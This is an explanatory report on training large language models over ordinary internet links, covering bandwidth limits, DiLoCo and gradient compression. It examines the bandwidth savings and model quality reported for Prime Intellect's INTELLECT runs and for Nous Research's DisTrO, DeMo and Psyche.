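# Training AI models over the internet: model sizes, compute and bandwidth savings achieved

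## Why does bandwidth limit training over the internet, and how can the traffic be cut?

Training over the internet, or decentralized training, means training a single AI model on computers in different places that exchange their results over ordinary internet connections. Developers normally train large language models inside a datacenter, where a purpose-built network connects thousands of GPUs, the processors that do the arithmetic. Since 2024, several companies, including Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Covenant AI, have trained models with billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) on servers in different countries. Their main technical obstacle is bandwidth, the amount of data a connection can carry per second, because the computers have to keep their copies of the model in agreement.

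### Data parallelism and all-reduce

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large body of text. In each training step, the computer runs a batch of text through the model, measures the error (the loss) and calculates a gradient, a list with one number per parameter that indicates how to change that parameter to lower the loss. A program called an optimizer then uses the gradient to update the parameters.

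In data parallelism, several nodes share this work. A node, or peer, is one participant in the run, usually a server with eight GPUs. Every node holds the whole model but processes different text, so each computes a different gradient. The nodes average their gradients before updating their parameters, so all copies make the same change and stay identical. Apart from rounding, the result is the same as if one machine had processed the combined batch.

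The averaging operation is called all-reduce. Nodes usually perform it by passing data around a ring, as described in *On the Burstiness of Distributed Machine Learning Traffic* (2024), rather than by sending their whole gradient to every other node. They cut the gradient into as many chunks as there are nodes. Each node passes one chunk to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers and passes the sum on, until every node holds the complete sum of one chunk. The finished sums then travel round the ring once more so that every node has all of them. With p nodes and a gradient of M bytes, each node sends 2 × (p − 1)/p × M bytes, the formula in *The Life of a Token* (2026). This approaches twice the size of the gradient as nodes are added, but never reaches it. By a theorem of Patarasuk and Yuan, restated in *Bandwidth Optimal Pipeline Schedule for Collective Communication* (2023), any all-reduce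 requires at least one node to send that much, so a better route between the nodes cannot make up for a slow connection.

### A worked example

*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) reports that links between datacenter nodes run at up to 3.2 terabits per second, while the servers rented to train INTELLECT-1 had between 500 megabits per second (Mb/s) and 4 gigabits per second. Home connections are slower still, with a typical upload speed of about 60 Mb/s according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). It estimates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) at that speed with plain data parallelism would take some 5,000 years.

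With settings from INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect's 2024 run, 14 nodes would train a model with 10 billion parameters over 500 Mb/s links, computing for 23 seconds per step. A gradient of 32-bit numbers takes four bytes per parameter, or 40 gigabytes (GB). In a ring all-reduce, each node would send 2 × 13/14 × 40 GB, or about 74 GB, which would take about 20 minutes. The GPUs would wait during that time, so they would be working about 2% of the time.

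If the nodes send 8-bit numbers and exchange once per 100 steps, the traffic per exchange falls to about 19 GB. Sending it takes about 5 minutes, after 38 minutes of computing.

| Method | Link | Sent per node, per exchange | Time per exchange | Computing between exchanges | Share of time computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, every step | 3.2 Tb/s | 74 GB | 0.2 s | 23 s | 99% |
| 32-bit, every step | 500 Mb/s | 74 GB | 20 min | 23 s | 2% |
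| 8-bit, every step | 500 Mb/s | 19 GB | 5 min | 23 s | 7% |
| 32-bit, every 100 steps | 500 Mb/s | 74 GB | 20 min | 38 min | 66% |
| 8-bit, every 100 steps | 500 Mb/s | 19 GB | 5 min | 38 min | 89% |

The arithmetic assumes that every link runs at its full rated speed and that nodes stop computing while they communicate. Nodes can cut traffic by exchanging less often, which provides most of the gain, by sending fewer bits per number, or by sending fewer numbers. They can also keep computing while the data travels.

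### Exchanging less often: DiLoCo

Nodes cannot simply skip the averaging, because their copies would drift apart. The standard remedy is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training). Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) developed it at Google DeepMind from earlier work on training across mobile phones. Each node takes inner steps alone, and occasionally all nodes combine their changes in an outer step. One round with k nodes goes as follows.

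1. Every node starts from the same parameters, θ.
2. Node i makes H inner steps on its own data with AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, and arrives at parameters θᵢ. It sends nothing during this time.
3. Node i computes its pseudo-gradient, the difference between its parameters before and after: Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ.
4. The nodes average these with an all-reduce: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δₖ) / k.
5. Every node takes the same outer step, using a method called Nesterov momentum. It updates a running total of past changes, v ← μv + Δ, and then the parameters, θ ← θ − η(Δ + μv). The next round starts from the new θ.

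The outer learning rate η sets the size of the outer step, and μ sets how much of the earlier movement carries over. With η = 1 and μ = 0, the outer step would replace θ with the average of the nodes' parameters. Douillard and colleagues found that momentum gave a better model than this averaging, and settled on η = 0.7 and μ = 0.9. Each exchange is as large as before, because a pseudo-gradient has as many entries as a gradient, but there are H times fewer exchanges.

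The original experiments were small by present standards, with models of 60 to 400 million parameters. In the main one, eight nodes trained a 150-million-parameter model with H = 500, starting from a copy already trained for 24,000 ordinary steps. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02 on held-out web text. (Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and lower is better.) Data parallelism with the same compute and data reached 15.30 while communicating 500 times as often. But a single copy that made eight times as many updates in sequence, also with the same compute and data, reached 14.72. DiLoCo therefore saved communication and calendar time but learned somewhat less per unit of compute. Douillard and colleagues list this among the method's limitations, along with diminishing returns beyond eight nodes.

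### Sending fewer bits or fewer numbers

Quantization means sending each number with fewer bits. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, so the sender rounds each entry of the gradient or pseudo-gradient to the nearest one. Rounding errors accumulate as sums pass from machine to machine around a ring. To limit this error in INTELLECT-1, Jaghouar and colleagues quantized the numbers only for transmission and added them at 32-bit precision.

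Top-k sparsification sends only the k largest numbers in each block and treats the rest as zero. The position of each number must be sent too, so that the receiver can put it in the right place. *Beyond Throughput and Compression Ratios* (Han, Vargaftik and colleagues, 2024) tested the usual implementation, which uses 16 bits for each value and another 32 for its position. Sending 1% of the numbers this way takes 0.48 bits per parameter, so traffic falls 67-fold compared with a 32-bit gradient, rather than 100-fold.

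Both methods discard information, but error feedback recovers much of it by adding what was not sent to later messages. If g is the new gradient and e is the leftover from earlier rounds, the node compresses g + e and sends the result. The new e is g + e minus what was sent. Small changes that keep pointing in the same direction therefore add up over many rounds until they are large enough to send. Nous Research's DeMo and Covenant AI's SparseLoCo both build on sparsification with this kind of memory.

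Researchers have not settled which kind of compression does less harm. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) cut pseudo-gradients from 32 bits to 4 bits per value without a measurable loss of quality in a 500-million-parameter model. Setting entries to zero, either by top-k or at random, gave clearly worse results. The tests used two copies of the model, and the result may not hold for methods designed around sparsification from the start.

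Gradient compression has rarely sped up training inside datacenters. *On the Utility of Gradient Compression in Distributed Training Systems* (Agarwal, Wang and colleagues, 2021) compared it with well-tuned data parallelism in more than 200 setups and found a speedup in six. Compressing takes time, and on a fast network there is little waiting to save. On a link thousands of times slower, compression can save much more time than it takes.

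### Computing while the data travels: Streaming DiLoCo

DiLoCo leaves the network idle for most of a round and then sends everything at once. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), this divides total traffic by H but leaves peak bandwidth unchanged. Streaming DiLoCo, the method in the 2025 paper, spreads the traffic out by splitting the model into fragments of a few layers each. The nodes exchange one fragment at a time on a staggered schedule, so each fragment is still sent once every H steps. They keep training while a fragment is in transit. When the averaged fragment arrives, a step or more later, each node blends it with the version it has been training.

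In the example above, exchanging the whole 8-bit model takes about 5 minutes. Exchanging one eighth of it takes 37 seconds, less than two inner steps, so in principle the nodes would never have to wait.

Douillard and colleagues combined fragments, overlap and 4-bit numbers with H = 100 to train a one-billion-parameter model on 25 billion tokens. The run exchanged 1.10 terabytes, compared with 441 terabytes for data parallelism, and ended with almost the same loss (2.66 against 2.67). They estimated that on an idealized network with a 1 Gb/s link, the run would take 0.88 hours instead of 109.

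Overlap has limits. Parameters that arrive late are out of date, and the 2025 paper advises against delays of more than five inner steps. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports that at low bandwidth a five-step overlap hardly reduced waiting, and that training became unstable and failed when the researchers used overlap without splitting the model into fragments. Nodes in Streaming DiLoCo must also keep pace with one another. In Decoupled DiLoCo, Google's 2026 successor, a central synchronizer merges fragments from whichever nodes are ready while the others keep computing. Models of up to 9 billion parameters trained this way matched models trained with data parallelism on benchmarks.

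### What a compression ratio counts

A compression ratio is the traffic of a baseline method divided by the traffic of the new one, so it means little unless the baseline is known. The example above cuts traffic by a factor of 400, which combines a factor of 100 from the exchange interval with a factor of 4 from replacing 32-bit numbers with 8-bit ones. Streaming DiLoCo also cuts traffic by a factor of 400, from 441 terabytes to 1.10. The interval again contributes 100, so the switch to 4-bit numbers contributes 4, which implies a 16-bit baseline. Against a 32-bit baseline, the ratio would be 800. Han and colleagues argue that 16 bits is the fairer baseline, since it halves the traffic with negligible loss of accuracy and modern hardware widely supports it.

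Some bandwidth-saving ratios describe a single message, and others describe the whole run. A node that sends a hundredth of its gradient at every step has the same total traffic as one that sends its whole gradient every hundredth step. But the second node's messages are 100 times larger, so it needs a link 100 times faster to deliver each one in the same time.

A compression ratio also depends on whether it counts data sent or data received. Ring all-reduce works because a sum of gradients takes up no more space than a single gradient. Top-k messages can grow when summed, since each node picks different positions, so most systems that use them rely on all-gather, in which every node receives every other node's message. If each message is 100 times smaller than the full gradient, each of 14 nodes downloads 13 messages, or 0.13 times the size of the gradient, compared with 1.86 times for ring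 all-reduce. That is about 14 times less data. The general saving is 200 divided by the number of nodes, so 200 nodes save nothing on downloads, even though each message is still 100 times smaller than the gradient. *Pufferfish* (2021) notes that the work of unpacking the messages also grows with the number of nodes.

### Utilization and learning

Compute utilization, shown in the last column of the table above, is the share of wall-clock time that nodes spend computing rather than waiting for communication. It depends on GPU speed as well as the network, because faster nodes need faster links to reach the same utilization. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) simulated a 10-billion-parameter model on hardware that finishes a step in 0.8 seconds. For 50% utilization, data parallelism needed 104.8 Gb/s and DiLoCo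 with H = 100 needed 1.4 Gb/s. With 23-second steps, as in the example, about 26 Gb/s would be enough for data parallelism.

Model FLOP utilization (MFU) is a stricter measure. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and MFU is the useful arithmetic done per second as a share of the hardware's theoretical maximum. As a rule of thumb, training a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) takes about 6 × parameters × tokens useful operations. For each parameter and token, two of the six operations are the multiplication and addition used to make a prediction, and the other four compute the gradient. Training a model with ten billion parameters on one trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP. GPUs fall well short of their maximum even when they never wait for the network. If they reach 40% of it while computing, and compute 90% of the time, the run's MFU is 36%.

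Neither measure shows how much the model learns from each step. Raising H always raises utilization. If the nodes never communicated, utilization would be 100%, but the run would end with k separate models, none of which had learned from all the data. Moderate values of H still reduce learning, though much less. In the 2023 experiments, raising H from 50 to 1,000 cut communication by a factor of 20 and raised perplexity by 2.9%. Han and colleagues propose judging such methods by time to accuracy, the wall-clock time a run needs to reach a given level of quality, which reflects both the waiting a method saves and the learning it loses.

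## What did Prime Intellect's OpenDiLoCo and INTELLECT runs achieve?

Prime Intellect, a company that rents out computing power and publishes open models, trained models over the internet in three projects between July 2024 and May 2025. OpenDiLoCo tested DiLoCo on models of up to 1.1 billion parameters. INTELLECT-1 used the same method to train a 10-billion-parameter model from scratch. In INTELLECT-2, contributors around the world instead helped improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model.

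### OpenDiLoCo

*OpenDiLoCo* (Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann, 2024) first repeats Google DeepMind's main experiment with open code. Eight nodes trained a 150-million-parameter model for 88,000 steps and exchanged pseudo-gradients every 500 steps. The model reached a perplexity of 13.73, while data parallelism reached 13.68 with the same compute and data but 500 times as many exchanges.

DiLoCo caught up with data parallelism only at the very end of Prime Intellect's run. In DeepMind's experiment it caught up by about step 64,000, possibly because that run started from a partly trained model and Prime Intellect's started from scratch. The slow start is a drawback for shorter runs. After 44,000 steps, eight DiLoCo nodes had produced a significantly worse model than data parallelism did with the same amount of training, and four nodes would have used the hardware more efficiently. Jaghouar and colleagues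 concluded that adding DiLoCo nodes improves the final model but does not speed up early learning as adding nodes does in data parallelism.

The researchers then trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on four nodes, with two different exchange intervals.

| Method | Perplexity, 150M model (8 nodes) | Perplexity, 1.1B model (4 nodes) |
|---|---|---|
| One node alone, with less compute and data | 16.17 | 11.85 |
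| Data parallelism | 13.68 | 10.52 |
| DiLoCo, exchange every 125 steps | not tested | 10.76 |
| DiLoCo, exchange every 500 steps | 13.73 | 11.14 |

When its copies synchronized every 500 steps, the larger model achieved only about half of the improvement that data parallelism gave over a single node. The likely reason is its larger batch size. Each step processed four times as many tokens, so the copies went through four times as much data between synchronizations. Synchronizing every 125 steps brought that amount back to its original level and closed most of the gap.

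For the demonstration over the internet, the researchers had the nodes exchange updates every 500 steps, the setting that had given the worse model. Four nodes in Canada, Finland, Texas and Delaware trained the 1.1-billion-parameter model over links of 127 to 935 Mb/s. They computed for about 67.5 minutes at a time, then took an average of 300 seconds to exchange 16-bit pseudo-gradients, which had worked as well as 32-bit ones in earlier tests. Communication took 6.9% of the time. The fastest node also had to wait for the slower ones, although all four had the same type of GPU. If the nodes had exchanged updates every 125 steps, they would have computed for only 17 minutes between exchanges, and communication would have taken about 23% of the time. The high utilization therefore came partly from accepting a worse model.

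### How INTELLECT-1 worked

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 on one trillion tokens over 42 days, from October 10 to November 22, 2024. Thirty companies and individuals contributed servers in five countries on three continents. The run started with four nodes of eight H100 GPUs each and grew to as many as 14 nodes, or 112 GPUs.

The nodes trained for 100 inner steps, which took about 38 minutes, and then averaged their pseudo-gradients with an 8-bit ring all-reduce. For each block of numbers, the sending node divided the range within six standard deviations of the mean into 256 equal buckets and sent each number's bucket as one byte. The receiving node replaced each byte with the average of the values in that bucket, added its own numbers, and quantized the sum again before passing it on. This conversion was slow in standard software, so Jaghouar and colleagues wrote a version that ran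 more than 60 times faster and overlapped the conversion with the transfers.

The nodes in a ring can exchange data only as fast as the slowest link allows, and link speeds changed unpredictably during the run. A background program kept measuring the bandwidth between every pair of nodes and arranged the ring to make its slowest link as fast as possible. Some global exchanges still took twice as long as the median. The private network software connecting the nodes also became a bottleneck, particularly between continents.

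Nodes could join and leave during the run. Each one sent a signal every two seconds, and the others dropped any node that sent none for six seconds. If a node failed in the middle of an exchange, the rest tried again without it. A new node had to download the current model and optimizer data from an existing one, which took 30 to 60 minutes. The other nodes could keep training during the download, but this caused small spikes in the loss when the new node began training. Prime Intellect paused the whole run instead, since nodes joined only every few days.

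The system coped with the loss of single nodes, but losing 4 of 12 at once affected the stability of training. The team went back to a saved checkpoint.

### INTELLECT-1's bandwidth savings

Prime Intellect reports a 400-fold reduction in communication compared with 32-bit data parallelism, from the same 100 × 4 calculation as in the earlier worked example. Compared with a 16-bit baseline, the reduction would be 200-fold.

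Jaghouar and colleagues also mention a reduction of "up to 2000×". This figure assumes 500 inner steps between exchanges, as in OpenDiLoCo's demonstration, but the INTELLECT-1 run used 100, which they call conservative. The software could therefore reach the higher figure, but the run provides no evidence of how good the resulting model would be.

The time spent on exchanges depended strongly on where the nodes were.

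| Location of nodes | Median exchange | Compute utilization | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exchange (baseline) | none | 100% | 43.3% |
| United States | 103 s | 95.7% | 41.4% |
| United States and Europe | 382 s | 85.6% | 37.1% |
| United States, Europe and Asia | 469 s | 83.0% | 36.0% |

With nodes on three continents, communication took 17% of the time. The text of the same technical report gives a range of 2–10%, which conflicts with these measurements and with the text's own average of 10 minutes per global exchange, or about 21% of the time. The 17% figure is safer to quote because it follows directly from the median exchange time and the 38 minutes of computing.

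The global median of nearly 8 minutes is also longer than the 5 minutes in the worked example, which assumed a steady 500 Mb/s. With 14 nodes, it implies each node sent data at only about 320 Mb/s.

These utilization figures leave out interruptions. The final phase of training began at step 74,700, about 80% of the way through, so the whole run had about 93,000 steps. At 38 minutes of computing and 8 minutes of communication per 100 steps, a rough estimate is that those steps took 30 days. The other 12 or so days presumably went on pauses for new nodes, restarts and similar delays.

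### How good was INTELLECT-1?

The fairest way to judge the method is by the base model, the model after training over the internet but before any further refinement. Jaghouar and colleagues compared it with older models of similar size, including Meta's LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B from 2023. All three models in the table were trained on one trillion tokens.

| Benchmark | LLaMA-7B | INTELLECT-1 (10B) | LLaMA-13B |
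|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 35.1 | 37.5 | 46.9 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 50.4 | 52.1 | 56.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 78.2 | 72.3 | 81.1 |

INTELLECT-1 scores between the two LLaMA models on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, as its size would suggest, though much closer to the smaller one. It scores below both on HellaSwag. The scores show that a 10-billion-parameter model can learn normally under these conditions.

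The comparison with LLaMA models is weaker support for Prime Intellect's statement that the 400-fold saving came with "comparable performance", because the LLaMA models were trained on different data. More than half of INTELLECT-1's training text came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages selected for educational value, which may have raised its scores on exam questions and lowered them on other tests. Measuring the effect on performance directly would require training a second copy of INTELLECT-1 on the same data in a datacenter, which the published comparison does not include.

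The chat version scored much higher, with 49.9 on MMLU and 38.6 on GSM8K, a school mathematics test on which the base model scored 8.1. But the team had first fine-tuned it in 16 rounds on example answers and 8 on preferences between answers, and had merged the best results. Some of the fine-tuning trained the model to imitate the outputs of Llama-3.1-405B, a far larger model that Meta had trained in its own datacenters. The chat scores are therefore poor evidence about training over the internet, because they partly reflect Meta's training.

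### INTELLECT-2: reinforcement learning

Prime Intellect next moved from pre-training, in which a model learns to predict existing text, to reinforcement learning, in which it learns from its own attempts at solving problems. The company made INTELLECT-2 by further training QwQ-32B, a finished 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba. INTELLECT-2 therefore does not show that a model of that size can be trained from scratch over the internet.

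*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how work was divided between a trusted training cluster and a changing group of outside contributors.

1. The training cluster published the model's current parameters.
2. Contributors' machines downloaded them and generated answers to mathematics and programming problems, with 16 answers per problem.
3. Separate machines, the validators, checked that the contributors had used the right model and followed the rules.
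4. The training cluster compared the 16 answers to each problem. It then changed the parameters to make answers like the correct ones more likely and answers like the wrong ones less likely.

One round used 4,096 answers to 256 problems and produced eight updates to the model.

This arrangement suits slow connections because all gradients stay on the training cluster's fast network. The contributors do not communicate with one another, and they send back only text and a small amount of checking data.

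Contributors can also work with parameters that are slightly out of date, because a correct solution from last hour's model can still help train the current one. In INTELLECT-2, the answers came from a model two or more rounds old, so machines could keep generating while they waited for new parameters. Before the run, Jaghouar and colleagues tested delays of up to four rounds on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found that its scores rose as they did without delay.

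### Sending out the model and checking the answers

The largest transfer was sending the parameters to the contributors. The file was 62 GB, roughly two bytes for each of the 32 billion parameters, so Prime Intellect did not shrink it by quantizing below 16 bits. The training cluster sent the file to relay servers in pieces, so contributors could start downloading before the relays had all of it. Each contributor's machine spread its requests over several relays, favouring those that had been fast and reliable. Delivery to all contributors took 14 minutes on average, or about 590 Mb/s.

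INTELLECT-2 did not reduce the volume of data sent compared with DiLoCo, since an 8-bit ring all-reduce of a 32-billion-parameter model would also require each node to send up to 64 GB. Its advantage was that nodes did not all have to stop for every exchange, as they did in INTELLECT-1. A contributor with a slow connection just produced fewer answers. Contributors also needed less memory, because generating text does not require storing gradients or optimizer data, and some of this work can run on consumer GPUs.

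Anyone could take part without approval, so Prime Intellect needed protection against cheating. A contributor might save money by running a smaller model or cutting answers short. The main defence was TOPLOC. While generating an answer, the contributor's machine recorded a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations every 32 tokens, which slowed generation by about 1%. A validator then ran the finished answer through the correct model and compared fingerprints. Checking is up to 100 times faster than generating, because the validator can process all the tokens at once instead of producing them one by one. The fingerprints still match when GPUs produce small numerical differences, but not when the model has been changed or more coarsely quantized.

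Other checks targeted subtler cheating. The system assigned problems by a fixed formula, so contributors could not pick easy ones. It also rejected answers that ended where the model was unlikely to stop. Validators inspected only a random sample of submissions, but contributors did not know which. Those caught submitting a bad file were removed from the run and faced a penalty.

Participation was open only for generating answers. Trusted machines did the training and validation and relayed the parameters, and a central server assigned the work. Jaghouar and colleagues acknowledge that this server was a potential single point of failure.

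### What INTELLECT-2 gained

Generating answers took about four to four and a half times as much compute as training on them, so contributors' machines did roughly 80% of the computation. This was partly because many answers were useless for training. If all 16 attempts at a problem were right, or all were wrong, comparing them couldn't show the model how to improve, so the system discarded them and requested more. Jaghouar and colleagues expect generation's share of the compute to grow as models tackle harder problems, which would make reinforcement learning even better suited to scattered hardware.

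The team ran two main experiments within about two weeks. In the experiment with shorter answers, enough checked answers for a new round were ready 22 minutes after each delivery of parameters, and training on a round also took 22 minutes, so the training GPUs were rarely idle. In the experiment with longer answers, collecting the answers took 29 minutes and training took 21. The team describes the overlap between collection and training as nearly perfect in both experiments. In the second, that would require contributors to have started on the next round before the previous one was complete.

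The improvement in the model was small.

| Benchmark | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 76.6 | 78.8 | +2.2 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 64.8 | 64.9 | +0.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 | +1.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 66.3 | 66.8 | +0.5 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 | −1.9 |

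AIME has 30 problems per year, so a gain of 2.2 points is less than one extra problem solved. The IFEval score probably fell because the training set contained only mathematics and programming. Training was also meant to teach the model to keep its reasoning to a length set by the user, but this did not succeed in the time available.

Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the modest gains to the starting point, since Alibaba had already trained QwQ-32B extensively with reinforcement learning. This explanation is plausible, and scores on the training problems did rise significantly. It also means that INTELLECT-2 is much better evidence that the infrastructure works than that it can produce good models. The run showed that strangers' machines can supply most of the compute for reinforcement learning at ordinary internet speeds, but not how far a model could improve this way.

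Instability was another limit. In preliminary tests, the larger models tended to collapse after a period of steady progress, and QwQ-32B collapsed sooner than a similar model that had not been trained with reinforcement learning. The team delayed the collapse by restricting the size of each update, but did not prevent it.

### INTELLECT-3 and the move to a central cluster

Prime Intellect released its next model, INTELLECT-3, in November 2025 and did not train it over the internet. Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) report in *INTELLECT-3* that they used 512 H200 GPUs for two months in a single cluster with 400 Gb/s datacenter links. The model has 106 billion parameters, with 12 billion active for each token. Like INTELLECT-2, it builds on another company's model, GLM-4.5-Air-Base from the Chinese developer Z.ai. It scored 90.8% on AIME 2024.

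INTELLECT-3's training software keeps some of the earlier design. It still uses separate GPUs for generating answers and for training, and still lets the generating GPUs work with slightly old parameters. Senghaas and colleagues note that the generating GPUs could be spread over several clusters. Inside a datacenter, the same separation keeps GPUs from waiting for the longest answers to finish.

In 2026 Prime Intellect has concentrated on selling tools and computing power to companies that train AI agents. No post title on its blog from January to early June mentions distributed or decentralized training. The last posts on related subjects date from mid-2025 and include one about a communication library for internet links that grew out of the problems with INTELLECT-1. The company raised $130 million in July 2026 and planned to spend it on larger compute clusters and larger reinforcement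 learning runs, according to PYMNTS's *Prime Intellect Raises $130 Million to Help Companies Train AI Agents*. In October it bought the startup Moondream, largely for technology that makes finished models run faster, according to Bishop (2026), *Prime Intellect acquires Moondream, a vision AI startup founded in Seattle*. The company may still be working on decentralized training, but INTELLECT-1 remains the only INTELLECT model that it pre-trained over the internet.

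## What did Nous Research and Covenant AI achieve by compressing each update?

Prime Intellect's pre-training runs saved bandwidth mainly by exchanging updates less often. Nous Research, a company known for its open Hermes models, instead had its nodes exchange updates at every step but send only a small part of each one. Covenant AI later combined small messages with infrequent exchanges to train Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model. Participants needed no approval to join the run.

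### DisTrO and the 857-fold saving

Nous Research announced DisTrO (Distributed Training Over-the-Internet), a family of optimizers, in August 2024. *A Preliminary Report on DisTrO* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2024) describes training a 1.2-billion-parameter model twice on 105 billion tokens. Both runs used 32 H100 GPUs, each holding a full copy of the model.

| | AdamW with all-reduce | DisTrO |
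|---|---|---|
| Data received per GPU, per step | 74.4 GB | 86.8 MB |
| Final loss | 2.449 | 2.373 |
| Training time | 17.1 hours | 19.8 hours |

The first row gives a compression ratio of 857, but its baseline of 74.4 GB is much larger than an efficient all-reduce needs. The model's gradient takes up 2.4 GB at 16 bits per parameter, and the baseline is exactly 31 times that, which is what a GPU would receive if each of the other 31 sent it a whole gradient. A footnote in the report supports this reading, giving the traffic of data parallelism as roughly the model's size multiplied by the number of GPUs. In a ring all-reduce, each GPU would receive 2 × 31/32 × 2.4 GB, or 4.65 GB. Compared with that, DisTrO reduces downloads about 54-fold.

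The 857-fold figure is correct for the size of one message, which falls from 2.4 GB to 2.8 MB. If a server passed the messages on, each node would upload only 2.8 MB per step, about 1,660 times less than in a ring all-reduce. Peng and colleagues note that this suits home connections, where uploads are usually slower than downloads. They calculate that an exchange would take about 7 seconds with a download speed of 100 Mb/s and an upload speed of 10 Mb/s. But steps in the DisTrO run took less than 3 seconds, so an H100 on such a connection would compute only about 29% of the time if it waited for every exchange.

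The experiment ran on a fast network rather than slow links. The all-reduce run averaged about 2.5 seconds per step, which is possible only on a fast network. The experiment therefore tested whether a model can learn from such small messages. On that network, DisTrO took 16% longer than all-reduce.

The largest saving with published pre-training results in the DisTrO report is 857-fold, but Nous Research has also advertised much larger savings. The report's abstract gives a reduction of "four to five orders of magnitude", or 10,000 to 100,000 times. Its text mentions 1,000 to 3,000 times for pre-training, based on preliminary tests, and up to 10,000 times for fine-tuning, but gives no data for either. The project's code page, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *DisTrO*, has a lower figure of three to four orders of magnitude. Later accounts dropped the distinction between pre-training and fine-tuning.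 Nous Research's *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana* claims savings of 1,000 to 10,000 times "in every step of a training run", and VentureBeat reported the 10,000-fold figure as a result for pre-training.

### How DeMo works

The DisTrO report did not explain the algorithm. In December 2024, Nous Research published DeMo (Decoupled Momentum Optimization), the method DisTrO builds on. In data parallelism, all nodes have the same momentum, a running total of past gradients, but in DeMo each node keeps its own. *DeMo* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2024) describes a step as follows:

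1. Each node computes a gradient G on its own data and adds it to its local momentum: M ← βM + G, where β sets how slowly old gradients fade.
2. It cuts the momentum of each weight matrix into blocks of 64 × 64 numbers and applies a discrete cosine transform to each block. The transform rewrites the 4,096 numbers as 4,096 coefficients, each giving the strength of one wave-like pattern.
3. It sends the k largest coefficients in each block, with their positions, to the other nodes.
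4. It converts the coefficients it sent back into ordinary numbers and subtracts them from its momentum. What remains serves as error feedback, without taking up extra memory.
5. Every node averages the coefficients from all nodes and reverses the transform. It then moves each parameter up or down by the same small amount, using only the sign of the result.

Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* compares the transform with JPEG compression, which discards the fine detail in an image. The analogy is loose because DeMo keeps the largest coefficients, whether they describe coarse or fine patterns. Random transforms worked as well as the cosine transform or slightly better, so the method does not seem to depend on gradients being smooth like photographs. The transform more likely helps because each coefficient changes every parameter in its block, while ordinary top-k sparsification changes only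 k of them.

Without the subtraction in step 4, nodes kept selecting the same coefficients and the model learned less. Subtracting only 20% of what was sent worked better than subtracting all of it.

### What DeMo saved

For a later revision of the paper, Peng and colleagues trained models of about 300 million and 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. The table shows the data each GPU sent per step and each model's accuracy on HellaSwag, the test of choosing a plausible continuation.

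| Method | Sent, 300M model | HellaSwag | Sent, 1B model | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 637 MB | 35% | 2,417 MB | 43% |
| DeMo, k = 16 | 14.9 MB | 38% | 55.2 MB | 47% |
| DeMo, k = 8 | 7.5 MB | 38% | 27.6 MB | 47% |
| DeMo, k = 1 | 0.9 MB | 35% | 3.4 MB | 41% |

The paper highlights an 85-fold saving for the smaller model at k = 8 and a 44-fold saving for the larger one at k = 16, both without loss of accuracy. At k = 1 the saving is about 700-fold, but the larger model scores 2 points below AdamW on HellaSwag and 6 points below its own result at k = 16. These ratios are more conservative than DisTrO's because the baseline is a single 16-bit gradient. The messages could also be smaller, because their size implies about 12 bytes per coefficient, while a position among 4,096 needs only 12 bits.

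All of these figures cover only data sent. DeMo relies on all-gather, so downloads grow with the number of nodes. In the paper's example, with k = 32 and eight nodes, each node sends 128 times fewer numbers but receives only 16 times fewer. The experiments used 64 GPUs. If each acted as a separate node at k = 16, it would download 63 messages, or 3.5 GB per step, only about a quarter less than the 4.8 GB in a ring all-reduce. Peng and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend DeMo for linking a small number of datacenters, each acting as one large node.

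DeMo's advantage in accuracy is also uncertain. The main experiments used a recommended learning rate for AdamW, because tuning it over such long runs would have cost too much. When the researchers tuned AdamW thoroughly on shorter runs of the 300-million-parameter model, the model learned more with AdamW than with DeMo in the same number of steps. DisTrO's lower loss in 2024 may likewise reflect a poorly tuned baseline.

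### Nous Research's training runs

In December 2024, Nous Research used DisTrO to train a 15-billion-parameter model on servers that Oracle, Lambda Labs and other companies supplied in the United States and Europe. Nous Research reports that the run passed 11,000 steps, gained nodes along the way and continued despite individual failures. It gives no figures for bandwidth or utilization.

The run used Psyche, the company's training network. A program on the Solana blockchain keeps the list of participants and assigns the data, while nodes send updates directly to each other. Psyche uses DeMo with two changes. Nodes can send just the sign and position of each coefficient, which makes messages more than three times smaller. They also start the next step while the previous step's updates are still arriving, and apply those updates one step late.

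Psyche's largest pre-training run, Consilience, began in 2025. Nous Research planned to train a 40-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens, but stopped after about 1.2 trillion, or 6% of the plan. The Psyche Foundation last updated the model in August. In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, the company said the run had proved that large models could be trained over the internet. It said it was moving "from provability to performance" and would next test mixtures of training data on smaller models.

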